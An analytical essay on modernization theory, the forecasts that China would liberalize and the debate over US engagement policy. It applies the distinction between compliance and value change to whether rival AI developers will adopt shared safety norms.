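# Whether engagement changes a rival's values, and what that implies for AI safety norms

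## Modernization theory, engagement and the difference between values and behaviour

Engagement, in foreign policy, means building ties with a rival country through trade, study, research and shared institutions, partly in the hope of influencing it. "Constructive engagement" with China became a catchphrase in Washington under the Clinton administration in the 1990s. Many American officials and scholars expected China to become more liberal and eventually democratic as it grew richer and better connected. Many of them relied on modernization theory, the claim that economic development and education make a society's values, and in time its government, more liberal and democratic. China grew much richer but did not democratize.

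A similar question now arises about whether rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly American and Chinese ones, will adopt common safety norms if they trade, exchange research and talk to one another. Learning from the older case requires separating two outcomes that are both called "influence". A rival may come to share one's values, or it may adopt a practice for its own reasons.

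### Modernization theory

The classic modern statement is *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), in which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset proposed that the richer a country is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. He defined democracy as a system with regular, constitutional opportunities to change who governs. He sorted the countries of Europe and the English-speaking world into more and less democratic groups, did the same for Latin America by a looser standard, and compared the averages. In Europe and the English-speaking world, income per head was $695 in the more democratic group and $308 in the less democratic one, and there were 17 people per motor vehicle in the first group and 143 in the second. In Latin America, literacy averaged 74 per cent in the less dictatorial countries and 46 per cent in the more dictatorial ones.

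Lipset was most interested in education, because there he also had evidence about individuals. In opinion surveys from several countries, schooling was a better predictor than income or occupation of whether people accepted democratic norms. He concluded that education comes close to being a necessary condition of democracy, though it is not a sufficient one. Germany had fallen to dictatorship despite having one of the best educated populations in Europe, but he argued that a single exception cannot overturn a statistical tendency. By the same reasoning, the theory can give only the odds of democracy in any one country.

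Lipset's figures also leave the direction of cause open. They compare countries at roughly one moment, so they cannot show whether wealth brings democracy about or only helps it survive once it exists. His own word, "sustain", fits the second reading. His explanation of the mechanism was thin too. The economist Robert Barro, who credits Lipset with stressing education and a larger middle class, observed that theoretical models of how economic conditions affect democracy were not well developed.

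The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel tried to fill that gap with values in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). Using surveys from 81 societies between 1981 and 2001, they argued that growth, schooling and wider contacts make people more secure and more independent. In their account, people who grow up in such security give more weight to self-expression values, meaning personal autonomy, free choice, equality between the sexes and a say in public life, and people who hold these values press their rulers for civil and political liberties. They thought the process was slow because most people keep the outlook they formed when young, so a society changes largely as one generation replaces another.

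Inglehart and Welzel amended the older theory in ways that matter for China. A Protestant, Confucian or communist past leaves a lasting mark on what people believe, however rich they become. Change also comes in phases. Industrialization makes people more secular and mobilizes the masses, but it opened the way to fascism and communism as well as to democracy. People come to value self-expression later, as work shifts from factories to services. The process can also reverse when threats to survival push people towards authoritarian institutions. Inglehart and Welzel found that the effect of economic development on democracy shrinks sharply after controlling for self-expression values, and they took this as evidence that wealth promotes democracy mainly by changing values. They acknowledged that the direction of causation between culture and institutions was highly controversial.

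The theory still has defenders. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, compares changing values to magma gathering beneath the crust of an autocracy. He argues that a regime can stay out of step with its people for a long time, so changing values don't imply a particular date for a transition. Autocrats can also slow the change by promoting an illiberal idea of modernity. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. Without a predicted date, there is no way to tell whether an autocracy that grows rich without liberalizing is a counterexample or has not yet had enough time to change.

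### Engagement as a policy

Engagement added to modernization theory the claim that outsiders can speed the process up. The columnist Noah Millman, in Persuasion's *Why China Didn’t Liberalize*, describes an American policy mix of support for democratic movements, free trade with the United States, and a place in the American alliance system for countries that democratized. The free trade policy relied directly on modernization theory. Trade would lift a country to middle-income status and strengthen its markets, and people with economic freedom would go on to demand freedom of the press and of assembly.

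Engagement could disappoint even if modernization theory is right and development does liberalize societies over two or three generations. The country might have grown without the extra trade, or the change might take longer than any government is willing to wait. The rival's rulers could also block one of the steps by which growth is supposed to lead to liberalization. Millman argues that the Chinese Communist Party embedded itself in private business, so that getting ahead still depends on the party's support and the new middle class never gained the independence that the theory requires. He adds that American sponsorship tied liberal ideals to American leadership, which gave a rival great power a reason to distrust them.

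Even if modernization theory is false, engagement might still work through the officials, scientists and executives who deal with foreigners. They could change their minds or their conduct long before the wider society does, and whether the country is getting richer would hardly matter.

### Four ways to take up a norm

Political scientists call this second route socialization, the process by which newcomers to a group learn to think and act as its members do. In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston (2007) divided it into mimicking, social influence and persuasion, and looked for each among Chinese diplomats in arms control and security forums. A norm can also spread in a fourth way, without socialization, simply because following it is beneficial.

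The actor follows the norm out of *interest*, because doing so brings money, safety or access to a market, or avoids a penalty. Its aims do not change. Conditionality, offering a benefit only if the other side meets stated conditions, appeals to interest.

In *mimicking*, an actor copies what the group does before working out whether the practice is beneficial or right. A newcomer to an institution, unsure how to behave, copies the other members' procedures.

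Under *social influence*, the actor wants to gain status and avoid shame. Johnston adds in an earlier chapter, *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), that praise and blame count only when they come from an audience the actor identifies with at least a little. The actor still calculates gains and losses, but in reputation.

In *persuasion*, the actor comes to see the new conduct as right or reasonable, without threats or payments. It may weigh the arguments closely or trust the person who makes them. Johnston points out that persuasion need not make anyone more cooperative, because two parties can also persuade each other that they are competitors.

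Of the four, only persuasion changes an actor's values, meaning what it wants for its own sake. The other three are forms of compliance, in which an actor follows the norm without changing its values. Value change and compliance can look identical from outside for years, until something that supported the practice goes away.

| Process | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The reward or penalty disappears, or the practice becomes costly | The practice stops once it no longer pays |
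| Mimicking | The group changes its own practice | The copier changes with the group, or drifts once it has learned what suits it |
| Social influence | The onlookers leave, or lose the actor's respect | The practice lapses, first in private |
| Persuasion | Rewards, onlookers and pressure all disappear | The practice continues, even at some cost |

Researchers cannot remove a great power's incentives to see what behaviour remains, so they usually rely on indirect evidence. Johnston asks for evidence that attitudes moved towards the group's after exposure to it, and that behaviour then changed in line with the new attitudes. The setting should also be one in which persuasion is plausible, and side payments and threats should play no part in the decision. Even this evidence can mislead. An official may voice new views for tactical reasons, and a government may seem to have changed its mind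 when only its personnel have changed. Scholars who doubt that socialization happens look for such changes in personnel.

Self-interested behaviour can also look like conviction. A company that tests its products because a faulty one would ruin it will keep testing even without inspectors. Removing inspectors therefore does not distinguish it from a company that tests on principle, though making the tests expensive might. Such self-interest can be quite durable, and for some purposes it is as good as shared values.

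Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, offers an alternative to Johnston's division. He separates strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion, which correspond roughly to acting from interest, playing a learned part and being persuaded. Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022), in *Pathways to socialisation*, argue that a rival may adopt a norm deeply in order to compete better, so adoption need not signal friendship. Japan's elites after 1868 energetically studied Western institutions and rebuilt their own state along Western lines, while feeling no common identity with the West. In 1885 Yukichi Fukuzawa, a leading advocate of Westernization, compared Western civilization to a plague and advised the Japanese to immerse themselves in it until they were used to it.

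Kobayashi and colleagues see the same pattern in China's turn to United Nations peacekeeping and Russia's to development aid. They trace the usual picture of socialization, in which a willing pupil learns from a teacher, to Eastern Europe after 1989, where governments wanted to rejoin Europe, but few rivals see themselves as pupils. On this account, how committed a rival is to a practice is weak evidence of its attitude to the country it learned the practice from, and adopting the new norm counts as a change of values only if the norm outlasts the rivalry.

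A country's institutions can be more or less democratic than its citizens' values. Welzel holds that Hungary, Poland and Romania built more democracy than their citizens' values supported in order to meet the conditions for joining the European Union, and that populists later won elections by exploiting the gap. In the 1970s and 1980s, the publics of Argentina, Chile and East Germany were more liberal than their regimes, and all three countries later democratized. Welzel also warns that people who reject liberal values are as likely as others to tell pollsters that they support democracy. Stated approval of a norm is therefore weak evidence that values have changed.

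### Rival developers, safety norms and three channels

In AI, the rivals are primarily frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic are prominent American examples, and ByteDance and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese ones. Governments can direct these developers, though the degree and means of control differ. The US government can use legislation, government contracts and export controls. In China, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, leads on AI. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a two-month campaign in which the regulator threatened "strict punishments" for social media apps that failed to curb "negative" content.

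China is not a single actor in this field, however. According to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, Chinese firms help shape the limits on their own systems through self-regulation and commercial strategy, and the prospect of foreign customers gives them more reason to comply. A claim that "China" has accepted a norm may therefore refer to a regulator, a company or the party leadership, which may have accepted it for different reasons.

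A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers build and release AI. One example is testing a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. Another is publishing a safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The word "safety" can also refer to controls on content. Chinese rules for generative AI also require systems to avoid unlawful or vulgar content, and a firm that obeys them may have done nothing about weapons.

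Norms can travel in both directions, so a model in which the West teaches and China learns would be incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Beijing is moving from exporting infrastructure and technical standards towards rewriting the global rules and institutions of AI governance, while Washington retreats from setting such norms.

The developers can influence each other through trade, research exchange and dialogue. Trade covers sales of chips, models and computing services, and the conditions that buyers and governments attach to them. It works mostly through the developers' interests. Research exchange covers papers, conferences, people moving between laboratories, and open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run). It allows copying and lets specialists judge arguments on their merits. Dialogue covers official talks between governments and unofficial meetings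 of experts, where status and persuasion matter more.

Johnston expects persuasion to be most likely when the problem is new, the persuader has authority in a small and close group, and the listener has few fixed views and some freedom from superiors. Technical researchers in an unofficial meeting fit that description better than diplomats with instructions. But the researchers' freedom tends to depend on their superiors' indifference, and neither government is now indifferent to AI. The people who are easiest to persuade may also have the least power to commit anyone else.

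### What a forecast about AI has to specify

Someone who predicts that Chinese developers "will adopt safety norms" may be talking about their behaviour or their values. Anyone can check a prediction about behaviour, for instance that five named companies will publish the results of dangerous-capability tests by a given date. A prediction about values would be that those companies would go on testing even if customers, regulators and foreign observers all lost interest. Evidence for this second kind of prediction is rare, and it may arrive only when the incentives change.

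Predicting that a rival's behaviour will change is different from predicting that its values will, and neither prediction implies the other. A company can run safety tests without caring about safety, and a company that does care may skip them because a competitor is about to release first. Incentives can change behaviour within months, and it can revert just as fast, whereas the kind of value change Inglehart and Welzel describe takes generations, though a small group of researchers might be won over sooner. The two predictions also require different past cases. Agreements that rivals kept while they had reason to are evidence about behaviour, and practices that continued after those reasons were gone are evidence about values.

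The difference matters because a government that mistakes a rival's compliance for conviction may drop the rewards or inspections that kept the rival compliant.

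## Dated forecasts about China and what happened

Politicians who expected China to liberalize rarely said when. After losing the 2007 election, former Australian prime minister John Howard told students at Harvard that a liberal economy and authoritarian politics would eventually clash in any country that combined them. The Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank that quoted the speech, thought it was too early to be confident that China would soon become a democracy. Howard's claim, like Welzel's account of slowly changing values, is hard to refute because it had no deadline.

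Unlike Howard, Henry Rowen, a public policy scholar at Stanford University, made a forecast that anyone can check. In 1996 he named a year and an outside body whose rating would show whether he was right, and the forecast turned out to be wrong.

### Rowen's forecast

Rowen's forecast used the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that classes countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on their political rights and civil liberties. He observed that, apart from countries that relied on oil exports, every country with an income of at least $8,000 per head (in 1995 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries) was rated at least Partly Free. China was growing fast enough to reach roughly that income by 2015, so he predicted that Freedom House would rate it at least Partly Free by then. This was a modest target, since Singapore met it even though one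 party has governed there since independence.

Rowen twice revisited his forecast that Freedom House would rate China Partly Free by 2015. Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, assumed that Chinese income per head would grow by 4.5 per cent a year, compared with an average of 6 per cent over the previous two decades. On his recalculated figures, it would reach $7,500 (in 1998 dollars) by 2020, and he moved the date for Partly Free to that year. He explained that the delay came from correcting his numbers, not from any change in China. Rowen (2007), in *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?*, returned to 2015 for Partly Free and added that China would be Free by 2025 if its economy and schooling kept growing. Rowen acknowledged that China had barely moved in the meantime. On Freedom House's seven-point scale, where 7 is worst, it had gone from 7 to 6 on civil liberties and stayed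 at 7 on political rights.

Rowen relied mainly on the worldwide link between income and freedom. In 1998, all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 were at least Partly Free, and all but Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were Free. Spain, Portugal, Chile, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea had become democracies at about this level of income and had stayed democratic. Rowen conceded that no strong theory explained the link, but he thought the pattern was strong enough without one. He answered the objection that China had never known democracy by saying that the same objection would have been wrong about many new democracies.

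Rowen also pointed to changes inside China, especially in the law. The country had about 3,000 lawyers when its economic reforms began and 110,000 by 1997. A 1989 statute let citizens ask the courts to review officials' acts, and a 1996 revision of criminal procedure widened the right to counsel. He acknowledged contrary evidence. A 1995 report put the conviction rate at 99.7 per cent, the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over the Communist Party, and the authorities had sent at least 10,000 members of the Falun Gong religious movement to labour camps without trial.

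By Rowen's own account, the needs of a market economy were the main reason for these legal reforms. Foreign investors wanted stable rules, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) expected them too. The party was therefore adopting courts and statutes largely out of self-interest, which gave it no reason to accept legal limits on its own power. Yet Rowen read the reforms as a step towards such limits.

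The worldwide pattern had a similar weakness. Rowen cited the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, who had found that democracy becomes "impregnable" at around $8,000 per head. Like Lipset's figures, this leaves open whether wealth causes democracy or only sustains it. Rowen's six transitions bear on that question, but he picked them from countries that had made the change. Freedom House also rated every remaining communist-ruled state Not Free in 1998, so none of the 31 rich countries can have been communist-ruled. China would have been the first communist-ruled country to join them, which made the group's perfect record weaker evidence about China than it looked.

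### The score

Freedom House rated China Not Free in 2015 and again in 2020. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers events in 2025, still rates it Not Free, with 9 points out of 100: 11 of 60 for civil liberties and minus 2 of 40 for political rights. The political rights score is negative because Freedom House subtracts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic composition of its territory, and China lost three for its policies in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia. The only point it earned for political rights was one out of four for safeguards against corruption. Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022, breaking with the practice of stepping down after two.

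Rowen's 2001 paper gave China a 7 on a hundred-point version of the older ratings. China scores 9 on the present scale, but that scale adds up different items, so the higher number does not indicate progress.

Slow growth does not explain the failed forecast either, because China reached Rowen's income threshold early. At 4.5 per cent a year, income multiplies by about 2.4 in twenty years. At 8 per cent, closer to China's actual rate, the same increase takes a little over eleven years and puts the country past the threshold by about 2012.

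The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Rowen never gave a probability, so a scorer has to supply one. If he meant something like "highly likely", 85 per cent is a fair reading, and the score is (0.85 − 0)², or 0.72. A coin-toss forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. In 2001 Rowen used the weaker word "likely" for a significant increase in pluralism and liberty by around 2020. Reading that as 70 per cent gives a score of 0.49, and any probability above 50 per cent would still score worse than the coin toss.

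A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even a perfectly calibrated person will be wrong about one time in seven when giving 85 per cent. It would also be unfair to count the missed dates of 2015, 2020 and 2025 as three separate failures, because all of them rest on one argument about income. The score is stronger evidence against that argument than against the forecaster's skill, because he was most confident about the link between income and freedom, and that part failed.

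### Predicting values rather than regimes

Rowen forecast how an outside body would rate China's government. At about the same time, Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, forecast what ordinary people would tell interviewers. Their forecast tests modernization theory more directly, because in their version development changes values first and institutions only later.

They placed each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and mostly reflects the importance of religion, family authority and national pride. The other runs from survival values, a concern with economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Most countries score between about −2 and +2 on each. They predicted a country's position from its income per head five years before the survey, the share of its workers in industry or services, its years under communist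 rule, and a constant for its cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Confucian countries.

In the formula, each extra $1,000 of income per head adds about 0.03 to the predicted self-expression score, and each year of communist rule subtracts about 0.018. Fifty years of party rule therefore lower China's predicted score by about as much as $28,000 of income per head would raise it, and the Confucian constant lowers it by roughly another half point. If one reads the formula as a forecast for a single country over time, which a comparison between countries can't really support, China's income per head would have to rise by about $560 every year to keep its predicted score from falling while the party stayed in power.

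Inglehart and Welzel tried the formula on the 64 societies that the World Values Survey covered in 1999–2001. The average error was 0.36 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second. Twelve of these societies, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, were new to the survey, and their average error across the two scales was 0.34. Guessing the world average for each of the twelve gave an error of 0.99, and guessing the midpoint of every survey question gave 1.43.

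This is a good result, though not quite as good as it sounds. The alternative guesses were weak. A stronger alternative would have assumed that a country resembles its neighbours, since cultural zone alone accounts for 59 per cent of the variation on the first scale and 52 per cent on the second. The test was also not blind, as Inglehart and Welzel acknowledged, because they already had the survey results. They describe the model as based on earlier surveys, but the regressions that supplied its weights cover 64 countries and appear to explain the same 1999–2001 scores that the formula then "predicts". If so, the formula is accurate partly because it was fitted to those scores.

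Some of the individual results for self-expression values are instructive:

| Country | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| Russia | −1.49 | −1.86 |
| United States | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| Japan | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| China | −1.47 | −0.61 |
| Vietnam | −0.88 | 0.27 |

China and Vietnam were the only two countries in the set still ruled by a communist party. People in both gave clearly more weight to self-expression than the formula predicted, and Vietnam had the largest error of all 64 countries on this scale. So if the theory's prediction for China was wrong at this stage, it was because people's values had moved further than predicted, and the regime still had not changed to match. But the scale also counts trust in other people and satisfaction with life, and a population can score well on both without wanting to change its government.

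Inglehart and Welzel then ran a properly blind test of their theory, which few social scientists do. Before the surveys planned for 2005–06, they published predictions for 122 countries, nearly half of which they had never surveyed. They predicted that China would score 1.20 on the secular-rational scale and −0.46 on self-expression. They also predicted that 2 per cent of Chinese respondents would call religion very important in their lives, and that 46 per cent would agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

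Inglehart and Welzel's *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) printed the map from the 2005–07 surveys. It included 13 new countries but looked very similar to the 1999–2001 map. Countries' scores in successive rounds of the survey correlated at 0.95 for self-expression values and 0.92 for secular-rational values. However, the similarity of the maps does not show how accurate the predictions were for each country. For countries that had already been surveyed, the 2005 predictions carried the old scores forward with a small allowance for trend, a method that does well whenever little changes.

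Still, this forecast did far better than Rowen's, because it was about values and his was about the form of government. A country's values change slowly, and its income and history are a fair guide to how those values compare with other countries'. Its form of government can stay the same for decades and then change within weeks. Inglehart and Welzel themselves wrote that rapid growth can help to legitimize an authoritarian regime. If so, the growth that carried China past Rowen's threshold may have strengthened the party for a time.

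National positions on the two scales held largely steady relative to one another from 1981 to 2007, even as trade and travel expanded enormously. These surveys do not support the expectation that engagement will bring a rival's values closer to one's own within a president's term or two. By the 2020s even scholars in this tradition were cautious about China. In the preface to Zhong and Inglehart's *China as Number One?* (2024), the last book Inglehart worked on, Mary Gallagher and Yang Zhong write that the relative openness of the early and middle reform years has gone, and that Xi's government is steering away from convergence with the values of the West and of many of China's neighbours.

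### What American officials expected

Rowen and Inglehart made their forecasts as scholars. Whether engagement failed as a policy depends on what the officials who ran it were trying to do, and the historical record on that is disputed.

The most commonly cited forecast comes from a speech President Bill Clinton gave in March 2000, when he was asking Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China so that the United States would benefit from China's entry to the WTO. *Matters of Record* (Thomas, 2019) recounts that Clinton said China was agreeing to import economic freedom, one of democracy's most cherished values, and predicted that "the genie of freedom will not go back into the bottle". Others went further. George H. W. Bush, Clinton's predecessor, wrote in 1998 that once people have commercial incentives, the move to democracy becomes "inexorable". In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then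 deputy secretary of state, said that closed politics could not be a permanent feature of Chinese society.

Critics have faulted officials for such forecasts. The journalist James Mann wrote in 2007 that advocates of engagement expected economic development to inevitably open China's political system. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both served in the Obama administration, argued in 2018 that American policymakers had expected China to become more open, and that neither diplomacy nor commerce had made it so. Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, has a somewhat different complaint, that China has become a revisionist power intent on changing the order in Asia and increasingly beyond it. The Trump administration adopted the broader criticism of engagement in its 2017 National Security Strategy.

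Johnston (2019) argues in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that the critics have confused two expectations. Officials did expect Chinese society to liberalize, as people with more varied livelihoods and more contact with foreigners demanded more choice and a more responsive government. But they did not think the political system would automatically follow. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told the Senate in 1997 that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, his national security adviser, said in 2000 that WTO membership was not, by itself, a human rights policy. Even Robert Kapp, who led the US-China Business Council and lobbied for the trade bill, testified that it would not create a multi-party democracy in Beijing or get people out of jail. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China from the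 Nixon to the Clinton administration, recalled that policy aimed almost entirely at China's conduct abroad.

Thomas reaches a similar view by comparing the 2000 speech with Clinton's three earlier major speeches on China, and finds it unusual. In June 1998 Clinton denied that commerce alone would inevitably bring freedom, and in April 1999 he warned against assuming that engagement alone could produce political reform. His seven National Security Strategies, published between 1994 and 2000, included calls for progress on human rights in China but never mentioned Chinese democratization. Their passages on promoting democracy were mainly about Russia, Central and Eastern Europe and some smaller countries. Thomas suspects that Clinton used stronger rhetoric in March 2000 because he was addressing a sceptical Congress.

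The documents support Johnston and Thomas on the policy's purpose, but the critics' account of what officials expected has more support than Johnston allows. In early 1997 Clinton said that the spirit of liberty would grow in China over time, compared this to the fall of the Berlin Wall, and added that he thought it inevitable. Johnston takes the remark to be about pressure on the regime from below rather than democratization, which is a generous reading because the regimes behind the Berlin Wall collapsed. In 1999 George W. Bush offered "no guarantees" but said in the same passage that time was on America's side. Officials hedged about the pace of change and the need for outside pressure, but much less about the direction of change.

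Thomas concludes from the record that officials genuinely expected some liberalization and also had many practical interests. This seems right. Most official statements cannot be scored, because they confidently predicted a direction of change but gave no date or threshold.

Officials did set out other aims that can be checked. In October 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which he expected engagement to draw China into international arrangements: security partnerships; open trade; arms control; action against terrorism, crime and drugs; the environment; and human rights. Johnston judges that by 2019 China gave more support to existing norms in all of these except human rights. Even in trade, though, the record was mixed. China's official tariffs fell a great deal, especially after it joined the WTO. But between 2014 and 2018 its barriers to trade in services fell in 8 of the 22 sectors that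 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tracks and rose in 10, mostly by small amounts.

Thomas reports the economist David Dollar's finding that China had moved towards American preferences on climate change, nuclear non-proliferation, and trade and currency imbalances. Dollar counted market access for American firms, the South China Sea, and democracy and human rights as disappointments. Where engagement worked, Thomas credits persistent diplomacy, pressure from America's partners and incentives from international institutions, which he thinks affected how China perceived and pursued its interests. These successes were compliance, and very little on either list required Chinese leaders to change their values. The items that did are mostly among the disappointments.

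### China without engagement

Calling engagement a failure implies that another policy would have done better, but neither side has shown what would have happened otherwise. Johnston presses this point hardest against the critics, many of whom assume that without engagement the United States would have started to balance against China two decades earlier and would now be safer. He answers with an equally plausible history in which Washington shuts China out of world markets and institutions in the 1990s. The party still rules, but the country is mobilized, hostile and has less to lose. China arms faster, puts more pressure on Taiwan, and helps North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programmes. Thomas imagines an isolated China as an Iran fifteen times larger and already armed with nuclear weapons.

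These stories show that the critics have left out a step. They are not evidence that the missing step would support Johnston, since nobody can observe either China. His argument is weaker when he credits engagement with a success of his own choosing. He notes that surveys find younger, urban and more internationally connected Chinese tend to hold more liberal views, and he concludes that development and integration, helped to a large degree by American policy, liberalized attitudes as officials had predicted. Testing this claim also requires a comparison with a China without engagement. Some of those people might have become more liberal through wealth and schooling alone, and people who already held liberal views may have been more likely to look for work with foreign firms.

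Rowen's forecast was wrong, whatever China would have been like under another American policy. Judging what engagement caused does require that comparison, which is missing. Engagement may have left China freer than it would otherwise have been, or it may have supplied the money and technology with which the party tightened its control. China's 2026 rating of 9 out of 100 is compatible with both.

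Researchers cannot observe a China that the United States did not engage, but they can compare countries that integrated at different speeds, or people within one country who had more or less contact with foreigners. These comparisons can provide some evidence about the effects of trade or study abroad in general. They cannot show how China would have developed from the 1990s under a different American policy, so evidence will probably never settle whether the United States should have engaged it at all.

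### Right, but too early

The most common defence of a failed forecast about China is that the forecaster had the direction right and only the date wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this defence "off on timing" in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected predictions from 284 specialists over about two decades. He found that experts used such defences mainly when events had gone against them, and that those who had been wrong changed their minds less than their own earlier statements implied they should. The defence can still be valid, because a forecaster who gets the date wrong may understand the causes correctly.

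In 2004 the political scientist Bruce Gilley predicted a democratic transition in China around 2020 and no later than 2030. In *The Young and The Restless* (2019), he stood by that forecast, while conceding that the large datasets on democracy still made the regime's survival far likelier. He thought the interesting time to forecast a change is before the odds have shifted, because afterwards everyone can see it coming. He gave economic and social reasons for expecting a shift. When the World Bank began measuring the quality of governance in 1996, Chinese incomes were half those of a typical developing country. By 2019 they were 50 percent higher than those of a typical developing country, but China's governance scores had not improved. China also had 17 million more men than women between the ages of 20 and 40, many of them in provincial cities and out of reach of the party's usual rewards.

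Gilley also named an earlier sign to watch. He had heard that provincial elites were quietly hoping Xi would retire at the end of his second term in 2022, and he thought their demands might create an opening. Xi stayed, and in 2023 the legislature gave him a third term as state president with no votes against. Gilley's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed, but the failure of the earlier sign should lower the odds of his forecast, which he already thought was less likely than not to come true.

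In *The Longest March*, John Chin (2017) tested the timing defence by replicating Rowen's model to check whether Rowen had read it correctly. He found that it did not imply democracy in China before 2030–35 at the earliest. If Chin is right, the missed 2015 date counts against Rowen's forecast but not against the theory, which never supported that date. This defends the theory only in part, because Chin's date is for democracy, while Rowen's first target was the much lower bar of Partly Free, which China has also missed. The two scholars also drew dates more than a decade apart from much the same model, so it cannot be a precise guide to dates. Chin did not expect China to become democratic by 2030–35 either, and gave further reasons for thinking that democratization would take a very long time.

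Others have avoided dates and described how change would happen. Nathan (2009), in *China Since Tiananmen*, thought the most likely path was a repeat of 1989, when widespread discontent, a catalytic event and a split in the leadership came together. No one can score this forecast either, but unlike Howard's, it gives observers conditions to watch for. Gradual growth in income or education is not one of the three.

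The timing defence is weaker for forecasters who expected change sooner. Suppose an autocracy past Rowen's income threshold has a fixed chance each year of becoming at least Partly Free. China has been past the threshold for about fourteen years, from 2012 to 2025. If the yearly chance were 15 per cent, fourteen years without change would happen only about one time in ten. At 5 per cent it would happen nearly half the time, and at 2 per cent about three times in four. The record is therefore strong evidence against forecasts, such as Rowen's, that China would liberalize within a decade of becoming a middle-income country. It is hardly any evidence against a forecast of liberalization within fifty years, but a government could do very little with that forecast when deciding whether to trade with a rival, and on what terms.

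## Statistical studies of income, trade and democracy

Researchers use a cross-country panel to estimate how likely an autocracy is to liberalize in a given year, and whether wealth and trade raise the chance. The panel is a table that follows many countries over many years, with one row for each country in each period. A single country doesn't provide enough evidence to answer either question.

In panel data, rich countries are mostly democracies. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, used data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and correctly classified 77 per cent of cases as democracies or dictatorships from income per head alone. By comparison, always guessing "dictatorship" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

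Like Lipset's averages and Rowen's threshold, the correlation does not establish the cause. Democracy may make countries richer, or an earlier factor, such as the way Europeans colonized a country, may have made it both rich and democratic.

### Does wealth create democracies or preserve them?

Przeworski and Limongi wanted to know whether wealth only preserves democracies or also creates them, as modernization theory holds. If it only preserves them, dictatorships end for reasons largely unrelated to income, such as a lost war, the death of a founder or foreign pressure, and the democracies that follow last longer in rich countries. Either way, most rich countries end up as democracies, so Przeworski and Limongi counted how often dictatorships became democracies, and democracies became dictatorships, at each level of income. They measured income in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences,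 and left out six countries that earned at least half their income from oil.

| Income per head | Years of dictatorship observed | Yearly chance that a dictatorship became a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 915 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 727 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 290 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 186 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 122 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
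| $5,001–6,000 | 78 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 32 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Democracies clearly last longer in richer countries. In the poorest countries, a democracy's expected lifespan was eight years. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above it.

The pattern is less regular for dictatorships, which became more likely to democratize as income rose to about $6,000 and less likely above that. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that no level of income predicts when a dictatorship will end. Singapore was still a dictatorship by their definition in 1990, with an income of $11,698, and East Germany had reached $10,433. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships in the data developed over a long period and reached $4,115, the income at which their model gives even odds of democracy. Brazil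 and Portugal democratized at about that point, as modernization theory predicts, but such cases were few.

They also warned against crediting development with every transition that follows it. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2 per cent risk of ending each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about an even chance of ending by 1995.

Przeworski and Limongi also argued from a simple formula. If *d* is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and *b* is the yearly chance that a democracy falls, the share of democracies eventually settles at *d*/(*d* + *b*). For countries above $5,000, *d* is 5.7 per cent and *b* is 0.23 per cent, so the share settles at about 96 per cent. (Przeworski and Limongi attach these figures to countries above $4,000, but they match their own counts for countries above $5,000.) Even if wealth made dictatorships fall much faster,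 it could raise that share by only about 4 percentage points.

This is correct about the long run, but it leaves out how quickly dictatorships end. If 5.7 per cent of a group of dictatorships end each year, half will be gone in 12 years. At 2.1 per cent, the average for all the dictatorships in the data, it takes about 33 years. A government deciding how to treat a rival would care a great deal about that difference.

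Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, argued that Przeworski and Limongi had drawn the wrong conclusion from the top of the income range. If development does end dictatorships, most of those that develop will become democracies at lower incomes, leaving few to observe at high ones. The table supports them, since the drop in the transition rate above $7,000 rests on one transition in 30 years of dictatorship. A second transition would have raised the rate to 6.7 per cent, the highest in the column.

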